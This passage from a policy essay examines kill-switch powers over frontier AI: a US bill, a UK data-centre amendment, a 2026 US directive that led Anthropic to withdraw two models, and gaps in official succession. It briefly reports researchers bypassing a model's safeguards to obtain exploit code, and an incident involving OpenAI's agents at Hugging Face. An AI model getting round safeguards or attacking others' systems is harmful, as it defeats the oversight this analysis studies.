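The bill's financial thresholds leave another possible gap. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, and an operator is covered if it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, the operator of a model released in June would have earned nothing from it the year before, so the rules would not apply to that operator during the months when people know least about the model. The secretary could close the gap, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions by regulation.

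A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide. If the secretary didn't decide by then, the bill would treat the request as refused, so the stop would continue. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

Keeping the stop in place is a sensible default for the first few days after a disaster, but the order has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must show before it may restart. If the secretary ignored the request, the company would have to go to court to restart its model, however weak the original evidence was. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

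The bill also doesn't specify who must be available to receive an order. A company would have to carry out an order "as soon as practicable", which could mean Monday if it arrived by email on a Saturday. The department's detailed rules, due 90 days after the bill becomes law, could require companies to keep someone on call.

That may not happen soon. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be one of the leaders of a Democratic House, which improves the chances of a new version. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on frontier AI, would have barred states from adding new incident-reporting duties. A revised outline published on 19 November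 would keep state laws that give people more protection.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

This year, British MPs from several parties proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) set out these powers in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a compromise of important networks that posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American bill, the amendment would let ministers act before a catastrophe happened.

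The amendment deals much more directly with absence and restarting. Its regulations would have to provide for secure channels for the minister to reach data centres, and for regular exercises to check that data centres could receive and carry out an order. A data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming work. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for an order within seven days. If officials switched systems off themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

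Shutting down a data centre is a crude way to stop one AI system, since the same building may also host a hospital's records and process a bank's payments. The option to stop only the AI system is therefore important, but it works only if the data centre's operator can identify which customers' programs belong to that system.

The amendment appears to have failed in the Commons, since a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net". The government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it investigate AI security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

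*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still in Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

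### A Friday-evening order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used a directive to take two AI models offline, without needing a kill-switch law. Governments had restricted AI products before, as in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. But the June directive appears to be the first government order that led a developer to withdraw a leading model worldwide.

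Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

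CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* emphasises that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A company that could have excluded only the people the order covered might have kept its American customers online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that can do this.

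Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of how access returned. The concern came from a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

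The directive arrived at 2:21 p.m. in San Francisco, so Anthropic's staff were at work. In Paris it was 11:21 on a Friday night, and a French company whose agents ran on Fable could have lost its model with no engineer on duty until Monday. Anthropic's other models still worked, so an operator could have switched its agents to one of them automatically if it had tested them on that model. Otherwise, leaving the agents stopped would have been safer, since a different model may handle the same instructions differently.

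### When the official's own post is vacant

A government can order a stop only if someone holds the office with that power and can lawfully use it. Under the American bill, the Department of Homeland Security would issue the orders. The department spent much of 2020 in a dispute over whether its head had any authority.

The dispute began when Kirstjen Nielsen resigned as secretary in April 2019. Shortly before leaving, she had changed a list of successors so that Kevin McAleenan, the head of the border agency, would take over. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, she had changed only the list that applied when a secretary was unavailable during a disaster, not the one that applied when a secretary resigned.

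McAleenan took the job anyway and later rewrote the succession rules. When he left in November 2019, Chad Wolf became acting secretary under those rules. The GAO concluded in August 2020 that both appointments were invalid, because McAleenan had never had the authority to change the rules. By its reading, the director of CISA should have become acting secretary in April 2019. The department rejected this conclusion, and Wolf stayed in the job.

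Several federal judges agreed with the GAO. In November 2020 one of them ruled that Wolf had lacked the authority to restrict a programme that protects from deportation people who were brought to the country as children. Wolf resigned in January 2021 after running the department for 14 months, and cited the court rulings.

If an acting secretary in the same position ordered an AI company to shut down a model, the company would probably obey, because the fines run up to $20 million a day, and then challenge the order in court. That would be tolerable if the danger was real, but less so if the secretary had acted on a weak suspicion. It could do more damage if officials doubted their own authority and hesitated to sign an order. The secretary has to act through the director of CISA, and an acting director might hesitate too. The bill names no deputy for the secretary or the director and relies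 on the general rules of succession, which failed in 2019.

British law avoids part of this problem. When an act gives a power to "the Secretary of State", any of the ministers who hold that rank can normally use it, so one minister's resignation or illness doesn't suspend the power. Sobel's amendment would also let regulations give some emergency powers to a person the minister designates. An American law could do much the same by listing two or three officials in order and giving the power to the next one if an official doesn't answer within, say, 30 minutes. The list should cover resignation, illness and disaster.

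### Whether governments should have the power

Supporters of letting governments order a stop point out that the people an AI system harms usually cannot stop it. Hugging Face could defend its own servers in July, but could not switch off OpenAI's agents. The developer could, but it bears the losses from a stop and would suffer only some of the harm the stop prevents, so it may wait too long. Governments already have similar powers over other products. In March 2019, for example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Even Anthropic, in its protest against the June order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

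A government order to stop an AI system can come too late. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only after it had ended. Under the American bill, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. An order issued after that report could prevent a second attack, but not the first. A government order also can't stop copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. If a British minister closed a data centre in Britain, that wouldn't stop a model that runs on servers in another country.

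Critics also worry about businesses that rely on a model the government could suspend. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping those businesses running. Bove mentions the risk to Anthropic's planned share sale if officials could turn off its models at will. Officials could also use this power for political ends. Before the June order, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That doesn't show that the order was a punishment, but an unexplained order to a company already in dispute with the government invites the suspicion.

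The earlier rule for deciding when to stop helps show how much evidence an order should need. If a needless worldwide withdrawal costs $1 billion and a real danger would do $10 billion of harm, the order is worthwhile only if the danger is more than about 9 per cent likely. If officials can instead suspend the few accounts involved at a cost of $1 million, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent, provided this would prevent the same harm. A government that wants to act early on weak evidence therefore needs narrow controls, as do the companies that would carry out its orders.

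The requirement to build and maintain those controls may be the most useful part of the American bill, because the company's own night staff could use them without waiting for the government. The power to give orders is harder to defend as drafted, chiefly because an order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. Congress could make each order expire after seven days unless an official renewed it and published the reasons. The June directive would then have expired on Friday 19 June, a public holiday in the United States, unless the government had someone on duty to renew it.
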